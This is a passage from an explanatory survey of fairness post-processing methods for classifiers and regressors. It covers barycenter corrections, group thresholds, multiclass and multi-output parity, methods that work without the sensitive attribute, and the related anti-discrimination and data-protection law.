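Σₛ pₛ(2Qₛ(u) − 1) = 2Q̄(u) − 1,

where pₛ and Qₛ are group s's share and quantile function, and Q̄ is the quantile function of the barycenter. Adding people reduces errors as long as Q̄(u) is above 1/2, so the best classifier stops where the barycenter's value is exactly 1/2. In the example, selecting one more A member at the cutoff adds 0.343 errors on average, while selecting one more B member saves 0.114. There are three B members for every A member, so the two effects cancel.

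Gaucher and colleagues show that the best classifier with equal selection rates can be obtained by thresholding a score that satisfies strong demographic parity. Constraining the whole distribution of scores therefore loses no accuracy compared with equalizing selection rates at only one cutoff.

The same corrected score works when the two kinds of error have different costs, so the lender can revise those costs without refitting the correction. If wrongly rejecting somebody costs 3 and wrongly accepting somebody costs 2, accepting has the lower expected cost for people whose probability is above 0.4. The same argument gives a cutoff of 0.4 on the corrected score, which selects 64.3% of each group in the example.

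Gaucher and colleagues assume that the probabilities in each group have a continuous distribution on an interval, without atoms or gaps. Gaps matter little because the argument about adding people still works. Atoms can require randomized decisions, as in regression.

### The price of fairness

The price of fairness in classification is the increase in the error rate when we require equal selection rates. Gaucher and colleagues give it an exact formula:

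E|f* − 1/2| − E|g* − 1/2|.

A classifier that thresholds a probability p at 1/2 errs with probability 1/2 − |p − 1/2|, so it errs less often when p is far from 1/2. A corrected score is the average probability of everyone at the same rank, rather than one person's probability. The formula still applies because everyone at that rank receives the same prediction.

In the example, the original probabilities differ from 1/2 by 0.125 on average, and the corrected scores by 0.0946. The error rate therefore rises by about 0.030, from 37.5% to 40.5%. Counting the changed decisions gives the same result. The classifier now selects 35.7% of A, and those selected have an average probability of 0.364, which adds 0.0242 to the error rate. It also rejects the 14.3% of B with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.557, which adds 0.0061.

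A's error rate rises from 30% to 39.7%, while B's rises only from 40% to 40.8%. About 63% of the selected B members are actually a "yes", compared with 36% of the selected A members. A lender would therefore see a much higher default rate among the A members it approved, which is another form of the conflict between parity and calibration.

The price of fairness is at most the average distance that the correction moves the scores, which is itself at most √U, the square root of the unfairness. In the example, U is 0.008125, so √U is 0.090, about three times the true price. The average distance, 0.075, is a closer bound but still much too high, because most of the movement does not change a decision. If every probability in the example were 0.3 higher, the classifier would accept everybody both before and after the correction, so the price would be zero, but √U would still be 0.090.

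The bound improves on the one del Barrio and colleagues proved for repaired data. It covers any number of groups and does not depend on how steeply the probability of "yes" changes with the features. An organization can also estimate the bound from unlabeled records if it trusts its model's probabilities.

### The F-score and similar measures

Accuracy can mislead when few cases are a true "yes". If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a detector that never reports fraud is 99% accurate. Practitioners therefore often use the F₁-score, which leaves out correct "no" answers. It is twice the number of correct "yes" answers divided by the sum of the number of true "yes" cases and the total number of "yes" answers.

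The F₁-score is a ratio, so it is not an average of losses over individuals. Gaucher and colleagues nevertheless extend the theorem to it and to a family of similar ratios. The best classifier under parity still puts a single cutoff on the corrected score, though the cutoff is no longer 1/2. For the F₁-score, it is the value θ that solves

θ · P(Y = 1) = E[max(g* − θ, 0)],

where P(Y = 1) is the overall share of "yes" cases. Without a fairness constraint the same equation holds with f* in place of g*. The right side falls as θ rises and the left side grows, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. Finding it does not require labeled records, because P(Y = 1) is the average of the model's probabilities.

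The table gives the best cutoffs in the example, where 45% of people are a "yes". Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among true "yes" cases and the accuracy among true "no" cases.

| Measure | Best cutoff on the corrected score | Share of each group selected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 35.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.45 | 50% |
| F₁-score | 0.312 | 89.5% |

The cutoff for balanced accuracy is always the overall share of "yes" cases. The best cutoff for the F₁-score is much lower here because that score ignores correct rejections. Using 0.312 instead of 1/2 raises the F₁-score from 0.50 to 0.62. Without the parity constraint the best possible F₁-score is 0.63, so parity lowers it by only about 0.01, much less than the 0.12 lost by using 1/2 as the cutoff.

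Gaucher and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated data, as a proof of concept. The two groups were the same size, and the single feature that predicted the outcome averaged −1 in one group and 1 in the other. An exact calculation for this design shows that the unconstrained classifier selects 16% of one group and 84% of the other, while the most accurate fair classifier selects half of each.

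### Separate thresholds for each group

An organization that makes only yes-or-no decisions can skip the corrected score and get the same decisions by applying a separate threshold to each group's original probabilities. Gaucher and colleagues show that the best classifier always has this form. Of all thresholds that average 1/2 when weighted by the groups' shares, the best ones minimize the average distance between people's probabilities and their own group's threshold. In the example, the weighted average is 0.25 × 0.329 + 0.75 × 0.557 = 0.5.

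Group thresholds are simpler to estimate. For a selection rate r, each threshold is the value that a share r of the group's sample exceeds. With 1,000 unlabeled records per group, the groups' selection rates in the example would typically differ by about 1.7 percentage points on new people. A lender could also still use the original probabilities to forecast defaults.

Group-specific thresholds are fair only at the selection rate for which the organization chose them. Some software builds them into the score by adding a constant for each group. In the example, adding 0.171 to A's probabilities and subtracting 0.057 from B's makes 1/2 the right cutoff for both. But if the lender later raises the cutoff to 0.6, it selects 11% of B and nobody from A. With the barycenter correction, it would select 7% of each group.

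The barycenter correction is therefore more useful when people will see the score or the cutoff may change. For a single fixed decision, group thresholds give the same accuracy with less work.

### Changing as few decisions as possible

Before this theorem, Jiang and colleagues had proposed a correction with a different aim. They wanted to satisfy strong parity while changing as few of the original model's decisions as possible, averaged over all cutoffs.

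If a person's score moves from 0.3 to 0.5, the decision changes only when the cutoff lies between those values. For a cutoff drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, this happens with probability 0.2, the distance the score moved. Averaged over cutoffs, the share of decisions that change is therefore the average distance moved, without squaring, and the Wasserstein-1 barycenter is the target distribution that minimizes it.

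For A and B, the target distribution is B's, so only A's scores move. Averaged over all cutoffs, 5% of decisions change, compared with 7.5% under the ordinary barycenter correction. At a cutoff of 1/2, the figures are 12.5% and 19.6%.

However, changing fewer decisions can produce more errors. At a cutoff of 1/2, the Wasserstein-1 correction selects half of each group and adds 0.0375 to the error rate, compared with 0.030 for the ordinary correction. The extra A members it selects have probabilities well below 1/2, so selecting them adds many errors per person. The ordinary correction selects fewer of them and instead rejects some B members whose probabilities are just above 1/2, which adds few errors per person. Minimizing changed decisions makes sense if keeping the original decisions has value in itself, for example because each change requires a review.

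The Wasserstein-1 barycenter may also not be unique, as Gaucher and colleagues mention. Suppose A and B were equally large. At rank 1/2 their scores are 0.3 and 0.5, and moving both to any shared value from 0.3 to 0.5 requires the same total movement, 0.2. A's distribution, B's distribution and the midpoint between them are all Wasserstein-1 barycenters. With a cutoff of 1/2, they would select nobody, half of each group, and 17% of each group, respectively. The selection rate would therefore depend on which barycenter the software returned.

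Jiang and colleagues tested their method on four public data sets, with logistic regression as the base model. Their post-processing version sorts each group's scores into 100 quantile bins and replaces each score with the value of the matching bin in the barycenter. They compared it with a method that adds a constant to each group's scores to equalize selection rates at a cutoff of 1/2. The gap in the table is the difference in selection rates between two groups, averaged over 100 cutoffs and summed over all pairs of groups. Data sets with more groups therefore tend to have larger gaps.

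| Prediction (sensitive attribute) | Error: original | Error: constants | Error: W₁ correction | Gap: original | Gap: constants | Gap: W₁ correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (race and gender) | 14.2% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 0.806 | 1.058 | 0.042 |
| Credit risk (age) | 24.8% | 24.8% | 25.8% | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| Subscribing to a bank deposit (age) | 9.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 0.610 | 1.057 | 0.062 |
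| High-crime community (race) | 11.6% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 7.649 | 2.679 | 0.680 |

The Wasserstein-1 correction had the smallest gap of these three on every data set. Adding constants widened the gap on two data sets, which confirms that parity at one cutoff can come with worse disparities at others. The comparison is not entirely fair to group thresholds, though, because the ones used on the income data were probably wrong. The constants should have nearly removed the gap at 1/2 there, but reduced it only from 0.413 to 0.327.

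The crime result shows how much accuracy can be lost in achieving parity. About 30% of communities counted as high-crime, so a classifier that always answered no would have been wrong about 30% of the time, slightly less often than the corrected one. Jiang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression with a penalty on Wasserstein-1 distances. On the crime and credit data, it had no gap at a cutoff of 1/2, with error rates of 31.3% and 30.6%. A classifier that gives everybody the same answer would produce similar results. Perfect parity on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a useful classifier unless the classifier also beats a constant answer.

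### Repairing scores for other fairness criteria

Many people who want fairness at every cutoff do not want equal selection rates and may instead prefer equal opportunity, which in lending means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in every group. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses the barycenter correction to approximate such criteria for two groups.

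Their method moves every score a fraction λ of the way to its fully corrected value, as in the partial correction for regression. For each λ, they compute the gap in approval rates among people who would repay and average it over all cutoffs, then choose the λ with the smallest average. A full correction is not always best, because equalizing selection rates can overshoot. For the earlier lender with perfect foresight, parity gave applicants in A who would repay a better chance of approval than those in B.

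The search for λ is easy because the average gap is a convex function of λ, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The gap averages the absolute difference in score between people in A and B who would repay and who have the same rank among the repayers in their own group. Both scores change linearly with λ, so their difference does too. The absolute value of a linear function is convex, and so is an average of such functions. Unlike the ordinary correction, this search needs labeled records, since it has to identify who repaid.

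In one test, a logistic regression predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and race was the sensitive attribute. The best λ, about 0.73, reduced the average gap among true high earners from 0.219 to 0.025 and the largest gap at any cutoff from 0.430 to 0.068. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, fell from 0.834 to 0.816. The method of Jiang and colleagues achieved almost the same average gap, 0.028, but its largest gap was 0.129 and its AUC was 0.800.

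Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues measure a repair by the average absolute movement of the scores and claim that the squared-loss barycenter minimizes it under parity. This is true for two groups of equal size, but for A and B the Wasserstein-1 barycenter moves scores less. The error does not affect the choice of λ, but their repaired scores are not always the least changed for a given level of parity. Also, a single λ can reduce the gap only as far as the scores on the path to the barycenter allow, so equal opportunity may hold only approximately.

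### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a model gives each person a vector of probabilities, one for each class, so people cannot be ranked by a single score. Demographic parity requires that the share of people assigned to each class be the same in every group. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, find the lowest error rate possible under this constraint.

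Each class can also be written as a vector, with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Suppose a person's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the classifier chooses the second class, (0, 1, 0). It is wrong with probability 0.7. The absolute differences between the two vectors are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, and half their sum is also 0.7. The two values are always equal, so if distance is measured by the sum of absolute differences, the error rate is half the average distance between people's probability vectors and their assigned classes. Finding the best classifier therefore means transporting each group's vectors to the classes with the smallest average distance.

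Under exact parity, the smallest possible error rate is

min over q of Σₛ pₛ · ½W₁(rₛ, q),

where rₛ is the distribution of probability vectors in group s, q gives the share of people assigned to each class, and W₁ measures distance by the sum of absolute differences. This is a Wasserstein-1 barycenter problem with an unusual restriction, since the common distribution may contain only definite answers. The restriction is the reason why a Wasserstein-1 distance gives the correct error rate here, although the Wasserstein-1 barycenter of the scores does not. Jiang and colleagues measure how far scores move to other scores, whereas this formula measures how far they are from the final answers.

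If the features determine the outcome exactly, only the groups' class frequencies matter. Suppose the lender with perfect foresight has two equally large groups, and 50% of A and 80% of B repay. Any common acceptance rate from 50% to 80% then gives an error rate of 15%, the lowest a fair classifier can achieve.

When the features are less informative, enforcing parity can increase the error rate even if both groups have the same class frequencies. In an example from Xian and colleagues, a third of each group belongs to class 1 and the rest to class 2. The features reveal everyone's class in the first group but nothing about class in the second. Without a parity constraint, the best classifier is always right in the first group and assigns everyone in the second group to class 2. If the groups are equally large, its error rate is 1/6, but it violates parity because it assigns a third of the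 first group to class 1 and nobody in the second.

Everyone in the second group has the same probability vector, so the best fair classifier needs randomness. The best fair rule that is a fixed function of the vectors assigns everybody in both groups to class 2, with an error rate of 1/3. A randomized rule can assign a random third of the second group to class 1. It is always right in the first group and wrong 4/9 of the time in the second, for an overall error rate of 2/9.

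Randomness is unnecessary if the probability vectors have a continuous distribution. Xian and colleagues prove that the best rule then adds a fixed bonus to each class probability and chooses the class with the largest total, with different bonuses for each group. Suppose a person's probabilities are (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and their group has a bonus of 0.1 for the second class. The totals are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.15, so the rule assigns the second class instead of the first. With two classes, the rule is equivalent to a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.343 for "yes" lowers A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.329.

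To estimate the bonuses, Xian and colleagues run the model on unlabeled records from every group. They then solve a linear program to find the common class shares and the assignment of records to classes that give the smallest expected error. The algorithm finds bonuses that reproduce these assignments, except for a few records near the boundaries between classes, and applies them to new people. The user can allow the groups' class shares to differ by up to α. If the vectors have atoms, adding a little random noise breaks the ties.

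Parity does not depend on the model's accuracy, but the error rate does. The error rate exceeds the lowest possible for a fair classifier by at most the average total absolute error across the class probabilities. If the model is calibrated within each group, the method gives the best fair classifier that uses only the model's outputs and the group. Sampling error depends mostly on the smallest group. With k classes and m records in that group, it scales roughly as √(k/m), so doubling the number of classes requires about twice as many records to keep the same sampling error.

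Xian and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, with logistic regression as the base model and ten random splits. One task was to predict which of five income brackets a person belonged to, with five racial categories as the groups. Another was to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Their method achieved smaller gaps than FairProjection, the only other post-processing method they knew of for many groups and classes, and was generally more accurate for a given gap. The advantage was clearest for occupations. Some disparity remained even with α = 0, especially when there were many groups and classes, and they suspect that the smallest groups had too few records. Recalibrating the models first, which they did not do, might have improved accuracy.

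### Several outputs at once

The class-bonus method returns only a final answer, but some organizations need the corrected scores, for example to combine several predictions later. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the barycenter correction to models with several outputs, and requires the joint distribution of all the outputs to be the same in every group.

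Correcting each output separately can still leave groups with different outcomes when a decision depends on several outputs. Suppose a college predicts each applicant's probability of accepting an offer and of completing the degree. In group 1, half the applicants have predictions of (0.9, 0.7) and half have (0.1, 0.3). In group 2, half have (0.9, 0.3) and half have (0.1, 0.7). Each prediction on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so separate corrections change nothing. But if the college requires at least 0.5 for acceptance and 0.4 for completion, it admits half of group 1 and nobody from group 2.

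A joint correction pairs applicants from the two groups so that their two predictions are as close as possible overall. If the groups are the same size, it pairs (0.9, 0.7) with (0.9, 0.3), and (0.1, 0.3) with (0.1, 0.7), and moves each pair to its midpoint. Half of each group then has (0.9, 0.5) and half has (0.1, 0.5), so the same requirements admit half of each group. The predictions about acceptance are unchanged, but every applicant now has the same prediction for completing the degree, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

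A joint correction can even reverse the order of people within a group, which never happens with a single output under squared loss. In a modified version of the example, group 1 has predictions (0.9, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.4), and group 2 has (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). The midpoints are now (0.9, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.6). After correction, the applicants in group 1 who had the higher predicted chance of completing the degree have the lower one. The correction therefore can't be defended on the grounds that it preserves everyone's rank within their group when a model has several outputs.

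Because the exact barycenter of many groups' vectors can take too long to compute, Li and colleagues use an approximation:

1. For every pair of groups, find the cheapest way to match one group's sample of output vectors with the other's.
2. For each person in the sample, average their own vector with their matches in all the other groups, weighting each group by its share.
3. Treat the collection of these averages as the common distribution, and find the cheapest way to move each group to it.

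With five groups, the first step takes ten matchings. The weighted sum of squared distances from the groups to the approximate barycenter is at most twice the minimum. With two groups and a one-to-one matching, the method gives the exact barycenter. Every group moves to the same distribution, so a poor approximation does not affect parity on the sample, but it does move the predictions further than necessary.

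These steps correct only the vectors of people in the sample, and a new person's vector has no rank from which to determine its corrected value. Li and colleagues therefore average the corrected vectors of sample members from the new person's group, giving more weight to those whose original vectors were closer to the new one. This is kernel regression, and its bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

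This step weakens the fairness guarantee. The bound on the remaining unfairness has one term for the averaging and another for sampling error. As the bandwidth gets smaller, the averaging term shrinks but the sampling term grows. The sampling term also shrinks more slowly with added data when there are many outputs. With ten outputs, halving it takes about 32 times as much data, and with hundreds of outputs, more data hardly reduces it. The sorting method for a single output has a much stronger guarantee.

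The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Li and colleagues corrected models that label several attributes of a face or several findings in a chest X-ray, and their method left less unfairness than competing methods at the same accuracy. They also corrected embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent an image, with 128 numbers per image in one model and 512 in another. Correcting each number separately left the groups clearly distinguishable, while correcting them jointly made the groups much harder to tell apart.

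On a task with several classes, their method also balanced accuracy and equal class shares better than the method of Xian and colleagues, particularly when they required more fairness. This could not happen with exact probabilities, because the class-bonus method has the smallest possible error rate for that kind of parity. The result must come from errors in the model's probabilities or from limited data.

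With two classes, requiring the whole score to have the same distribution in every group does not reduce accuracy, but the proof depends on ranks and does not extend to vectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that joint parity may reduce accuracy more than a task requires. If an organization needs only a final choice among several classes, the class bonuses are the better option. Joint parity is worth any extra loss of accuracy when different users will apply their own weights or cutoffs to the same predictions.

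## When the model may not see the sensitive attribute

The barycenter correction uses a person's rank within their group, so it requires the person's group. But an organization may have no record of people's groups, or the law may forbid it from using them or even asking about them. In the unaware setting, a prediction must depend only on a person's features, although the organization may still have group labels for the records it uses to fit the correction.

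### What the law restricts

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently in employment because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of these characteristics when they select or promote people. If a model's prediction counts as an employment test, this rules out both the barycenter-corrected score and separate group thresholds.

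The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids similar discrimination in lending. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage applications. Many lenders therefore have no group labels.

In the European Union, Directive 2004/113/EC forbids insurers to charge different premiums based on sex. The directive originally let countries make exceptions based on actuarial data, but the Court of Justice struck down this option in the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, effective December 21, 2012. An insurer therefore can't use the correction described earlier, because it charges different premiums to a man and a woman with the same estimated risk. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right.

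Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on race, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and requires them to delete it afterward. A provider could then have the sensitive attribute when fitting a correction but not when making predictions.

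### Why guessing the group fails

Generali Lince and colleagues show by example that an obvious workaround, guessing each person's group from their features and applying the ordinary correction, can fail. In one example, rescaled here, two groups are the same size, and predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in group 1 and from 50 to 100 in group 2. Anyone with a prediction below 50 must be in group 1. Above 50, members of group 2 outnumber members of group 1 by two to one, so the best guess is always group 2.

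With the true groups, the correction would give half of each group a corrected value of at least 62.5. With guessed groups, half of group 2 but only a quarter of group 1 reaches that value, because the upper half of group 1 receives the correction meant for group 2. The KS distance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, not to zero. Averaging the two possible corrected values, weighted by the probability of each group, leaves a slightly larger distance of 0.3.

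Equalizing predictions between the guessed groups doesn't work either, because each guessed group is a mixture of the real ones. In another example, the guessed groups have identical distributions, but 40% of one real group and 60% of the other are in the lower half of the range.

### Two numbers per person

Divol and Gaucher (2026), in *Demographic Parity in Regression and Classification Within the Unawareness Framework*, find the most accurate predictor for two groups under squared loss. It depends on a person's features x only through two numbers. One is the predicted outcome η(x), the average outcome among people with those features. The other is

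Δ(x) = P(S = 1 | x)/p₁ − P(S = 2 | x)/p₂,

where S is the person's group and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ is positive if the features are more common in group 1, negative if they are more common in group 2, and zero if they are equally common in both.

People with Δ = 0 add equally to both groups' distributions of predictions, whatever prediction they receive, so the best rule leaves their predictions at η(x). Every other combination of features has a surplus of one group. Parity requires the surplus of group 1 to receive the same distribution of predictions as the surplus of group 2.

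For example, suppose the groups are the same size. There are 200 people with a predicted outcome of 30, of whom 120 are in group 1 and 80 in group 2. Another 50 people have a predicted outcome of 50, of whom 5 are in group 1 and 45 in group 2. The first set has 40 more people from group 1, and the second has 40 more from group 2. If all 250 people receive the same prediction, these surpluses cancel, leaving 125 people from each group. The best shared prediction is the average of their predicted outcomes, 34. Predictions for the smaller set move by 16 and those for the larger set by only 4, since moving the larger set affects four times as many people.

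When features say little about the group, moving a given surplus means moving many people. The cost of moving one unit of surplus from η to a new value q is therefore

(η − q)²/|Δ|.

In the example, |Δ| is 0.4 for the larger set and 1.6 for the smaller one. The best rule moves both surpluses to a common distribution at the lowest total cost. This is a transport problem from two dimensions to one, because each person starts with a pair (η, Δ) and ends with a single number. If the solution matches (η₁, Δ₁) with (η₂, Δ₂), both receive

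q = (|Δ₂|η₁ + |Δ₁|η₂)/(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|).

The matching minimizes the average of (η₁ − η₂)²/(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|). If the features include the group, |Δ| is 1/p₁ throughout group 1 and 1/p₂ throughout group 2, and the formula gives the ordinary barycenter.

There is usually no explicit formula for the matching, because pairs of numbers have no single order from lowest to highest. Divol and Gaucher prove that the optimal predictor is unique and deterministic if no positive share of either surplus lies on a curve that gives one value of η for each value of Δ. This extends the earlier condition that rules out atoms. The result covers only two groups and single-number predictions.

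### A weak signal can make parity expensive

The best predictor that can use the group is at least as accurate as any predictor that can't, because it could ignore the group. The difference in accuracy can be very large when the features reveal only a little about the group.

Suppose 1,000 people have a predicted outcome of 30, with 510 in group 1 and 490 in group 2. Another 1,000 have a predicted outcome of 50, with 490 in group 1 and 510 in group 2. A cutoff at 40 selects 49% of group 1 and 51% of group 2. If the correction may use group membership, it can achieve exact parity by changing the predictions for 20 people in each group to 40, which adds 2 to the average squared error. If it may not use group membership, exact parity requires both sets of people to receive the same distribution of predictions. The best choice is then to predict 40 for everybody, which adds 100 to the average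 squared error and removes any distinction between the two sets.

If the features revealed nothing about the group, parity would already hold with no added error. The error added by enforcing parity can therefore jump as soon as a slight dependence appears. In a simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues, their FAUST algorithm moved predictions toward the overall average when the dependence was weak, and the error rose sharply. Tolerating a small gap avoids this jump. In the example, an organization that accepts a difference of two percentage points need not change any predictions.

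### When a fair score still gives the best decisions

When the model takes the group as an input, thresholding the corrected score at any cutoff gives the most accurate classifier with equal selection rates. Divol and Gaucher show that this can fail in the unaware setting.

For a cutoff y, which depends on the relative costs of the two kinds of error, the best fair classifier answers yes when

η(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x).

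The number κ is set to equalize the selection rates, and it can change with y. The classifiers are nested if anybody rejected at one cutoff is also rejected at every higher cutoff. Thresholding a single score produces nested decisions, so if the best classifiers aren't nested, no score can reproduce them all. If they are nested, we can define each person's score as the highest cutoff at which they are accepted. Divol and Gaucher prove that this score is the optimal fair regression, and that thresholding it gives the best fair classifier at every cutoff.

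The table adapts one of their examples to a lender with two groups of 300 applicants.

| Type | Group 1 | Group 2 | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80 | 20 | 80% to 90% |
| X | 20 | 80 | 80% to 90% |
| Y | 130 | 70 | 70% to 80% |
| Z | 70 | 130 | 20% to 30% |

If both errors count equally, the cutoff is 50%. Without a fairness constraint, the lender accepts types W, X and Y, which include 230 people from group 1 and 170 from group 2. It can remove the difference of 60 by rejecting W, rejecting Y or accepting Z. Rejecting W adds 70 errors on average, while each of the other two options adds 100. The best fair classifier therefore rejects W, even though its members are among the most likely to repay.

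Suppose instead that wrongly accepting somebody is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, so the cutoff is 80%. The lender accepts W and X, which include 100 people from each group, so no adjustment is needed. Applicants of type W are therefore accepted under this strict standard, even though they were rejected under the lenient one.

The best classifiers are always nested when the model takes the group as an input. When it doesn't, thresholding a fair regression may cause more errors than necessary, so a lender that makes only one kind of decision should estimate κ directly.

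### Three algorithms

FAUST estimates the solution to the transport problem in four steps:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome and another to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group. Use them to compute η and Δ for every record.
2. Separate the records with positive Δ from those with negative Δ, and weight each record by |Δ| so that the two sets represent the surpluses.
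3. Find the cheapest matching between the two sets. Give each record the average of the values q from its matches.
4. Train a random forest to predict these new values from η and Δ, and use it for new people.

The procedure takes about 15 seconds for 10,000 records but 45 minutes for 50,000. Matching random batches of 500 and averaging the results took about 4 seconds for 200,000 records, with almost no loss of accuracy. FAUST can also correct predictions partway. It has no proven bound on the unfairness that remains with a finite sample.

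Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, restrict predictions to a grid of evenly spaced values. For each combination of features, their method assigns a probability to every grid value and draws the prediction at random with those probabilities. Parity means that each grid value has the same average probability in every group. This condition and the expected squared error are both linear in the probabilities, so the best rule solves a linear program for any number of groups.

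Because that program can be very large, the method adds a small reward for spreading the probabilities out. With 2L + 1 grid values, the reward raises the squared error by at most ln(2L + 1)/β, where a larger β means a smaller reward. The probability of a grid value v is then proportional to

exp(β(a(v, x) − (η(x) − v)²)).

The adjustment a(v, x) lowers the probability of v for people whose features are typical of a group that would otherwise receive v too often. The algorithm learns these adjustments in many small steps, each using one person's features but not their outcome. The slope of the function it minimizes measures how far the predictions are from parity, so the algorithm has to make the slope itself small. If the estimates of η and the group probabilities are accurate, then after T steps the bounds on unfairness and added error shrink like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. However,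 two people with identical features can receive different predictions.

*FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) converts methods that penalize unfairness during training into post-processing methods. It keeps the base model fixed and trains a small additional model that uses each person's features to calculate an amount to add to their prediction. It works with many fairness criteria, and the paper reports that it preserves the trade-offs of the original training methods.

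### Measured results

Generali Lince and colleagues compared the three algorithms on the same tests used for FAUST with known groups, again aiming for exact parity. They estimated group probabilities with logistic regression. The table shows how much squared error rose and what share of the original Wasserstein-2 distance remained. The last row repeats the earlier results for known groups.

| Method | Census age: error | Census age: W₂ left | Law grades: error | Law grades: W₂ left | Crime: error | Crime: W₂ left |
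|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST, group hidden | +6% | 7% | +5% | 11% | +90% | 9% |
| Grid method | +6% | 23% | +6% | 41% | +100% | 17% |
| FRAPPÉ | +6% | 10% | +52% | 68% | +137% | 35% |
| Guessed group | 0% | 85% | +3% | 37% | +71% | 23% |
| FAUST, group known | +1% | 6% | +3% | 11% | +64% | 13% |

FAUST left less of the W₂ distance than the grid method at about the same error, but W₂ is the measure FAUST is designed to reduce. The two methods nearly tied on the KS distance, each leaving between 13% and 18% of it on every data set. FAUST trained faster, taking 31 seconds on the law school data compared with 110 seconds for the grid method.

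FRAPPÉ did much worse than the other methods on the law school and crime data. On the law school data, predicting the same grade for everyone would have achieved exact parity with a smaller error. The researchers attribute the poor results to unstable training under a strict penalty. They tested only one small network, so the results may not apply to other versions of FRAPPÉ or to looser parity requirements.

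Guessing the group hardly helped on the census data but removed most of the gap on the crime data, where it raised error less than FAUST did. The paper's claim that the approach completely fails is therefore too strong. Guessing the group partially corrects the gap, but the user can't choose by how much.

Exact parity greatly increased prediction error on the crime data. In a separate benchmark on the same data, squared error was 0.022 for the uncorrected linear model, 0.045 for FAUST, 0.043 for the grid method and 0.055 for predicting the same crime rate everywhere. FAUST therefore lost about 70% of the linear model's improvement over a constant prediction.

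Hiding the group also makes parity depend on how well a model estimates group membership, whereas the earlier fairness bounds for known groups don't depend on any model's accuracy. Adding noise to the estimated group probabilities made FAUST correct too little, and the gap between the groups grew. Noise in the predicted outcomes increased the error but left the gap small.

### The proxy objection

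Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that hiding the group from the model often replaces open differences in treatment with hidden ones. If the other features determine the group, the model can apply any group-specific rule without using the group as an input. If they only partly predict it, the model treats people according to how closely they resemble each group.

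They illustrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. A training method that equalized hiring rates without using gender in its predictions favored applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less.

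A second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. To imitate past bias, the researchers relabeled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The fairness method changed the decisions for 43 test applicants from admission to rejection, including 5 women whose features resembled men's. It raised women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds for men and women could raise this to almost 100% while lowering accuracy by less than 1%.

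These experiments used a single training method, so they did not show whether a better algorithm could avoid the problem. Divol and Gaucher's theorem shows that even the optimal predictor uses Δ, so it can depend on a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome but helps predict the group.

A predictor that cannot see the sensitive attribute cannot both satisfy parity and preserve strict order within each group, unless the original predictions already satisfied parity or some features reveal the group with certainty. Suppose a predictor did both. Each corrected value would then have the same rank in both groups and correspond to one original prediction in each. But people with the same features can belong to either group, and they get the same original and corrected predictions whichever group they are in. The two original predictions must therefore be equal at every rank, so the original predictions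 already satisfied parity.

In the earlier example with 250 people, those with a predicted outcome of 30 move to 34. Someone with a predicted outcome of 33 and features equally common in both groups stays at 33, and so falls behind members of their own group who started lower. The ordinary barycenter correction never reorders people within a group, so it can be defended on the grounds that each group's best-ranked members stay best-ranked. That defense doesn't apply when the model may not see the sensitive attribute.

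The unaware setting also gives organizations an incentive to collect proxies for the sensitive attribute. In the example where parity raised the loss by 100 instead of 2, adding a feature that revealed the group would remove most of the extra loss, even if the feature was unrelated to the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that such methods may amplify the injustices they are meant to address once people respond to the incentives the methods create.

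Hiding the group also may not make a correction lawful. Lipton and colleagues argue that designing a model with fairness in mind before using it is consistent with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a promotion test for firefighters. But they add that disparate treatment includes intentional discrimination through proxies, and that a model that reconstructs the group should be no less suspect than one that uses it directly. In European insurance, a feature that affects premiums only because it predicts sex is not a true risk factor in its own right. Calculating Δ may also raise a data protection problem, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic. An organization that can't lawfully use people's groups should therefore not assume that it may use estimates of those groups.
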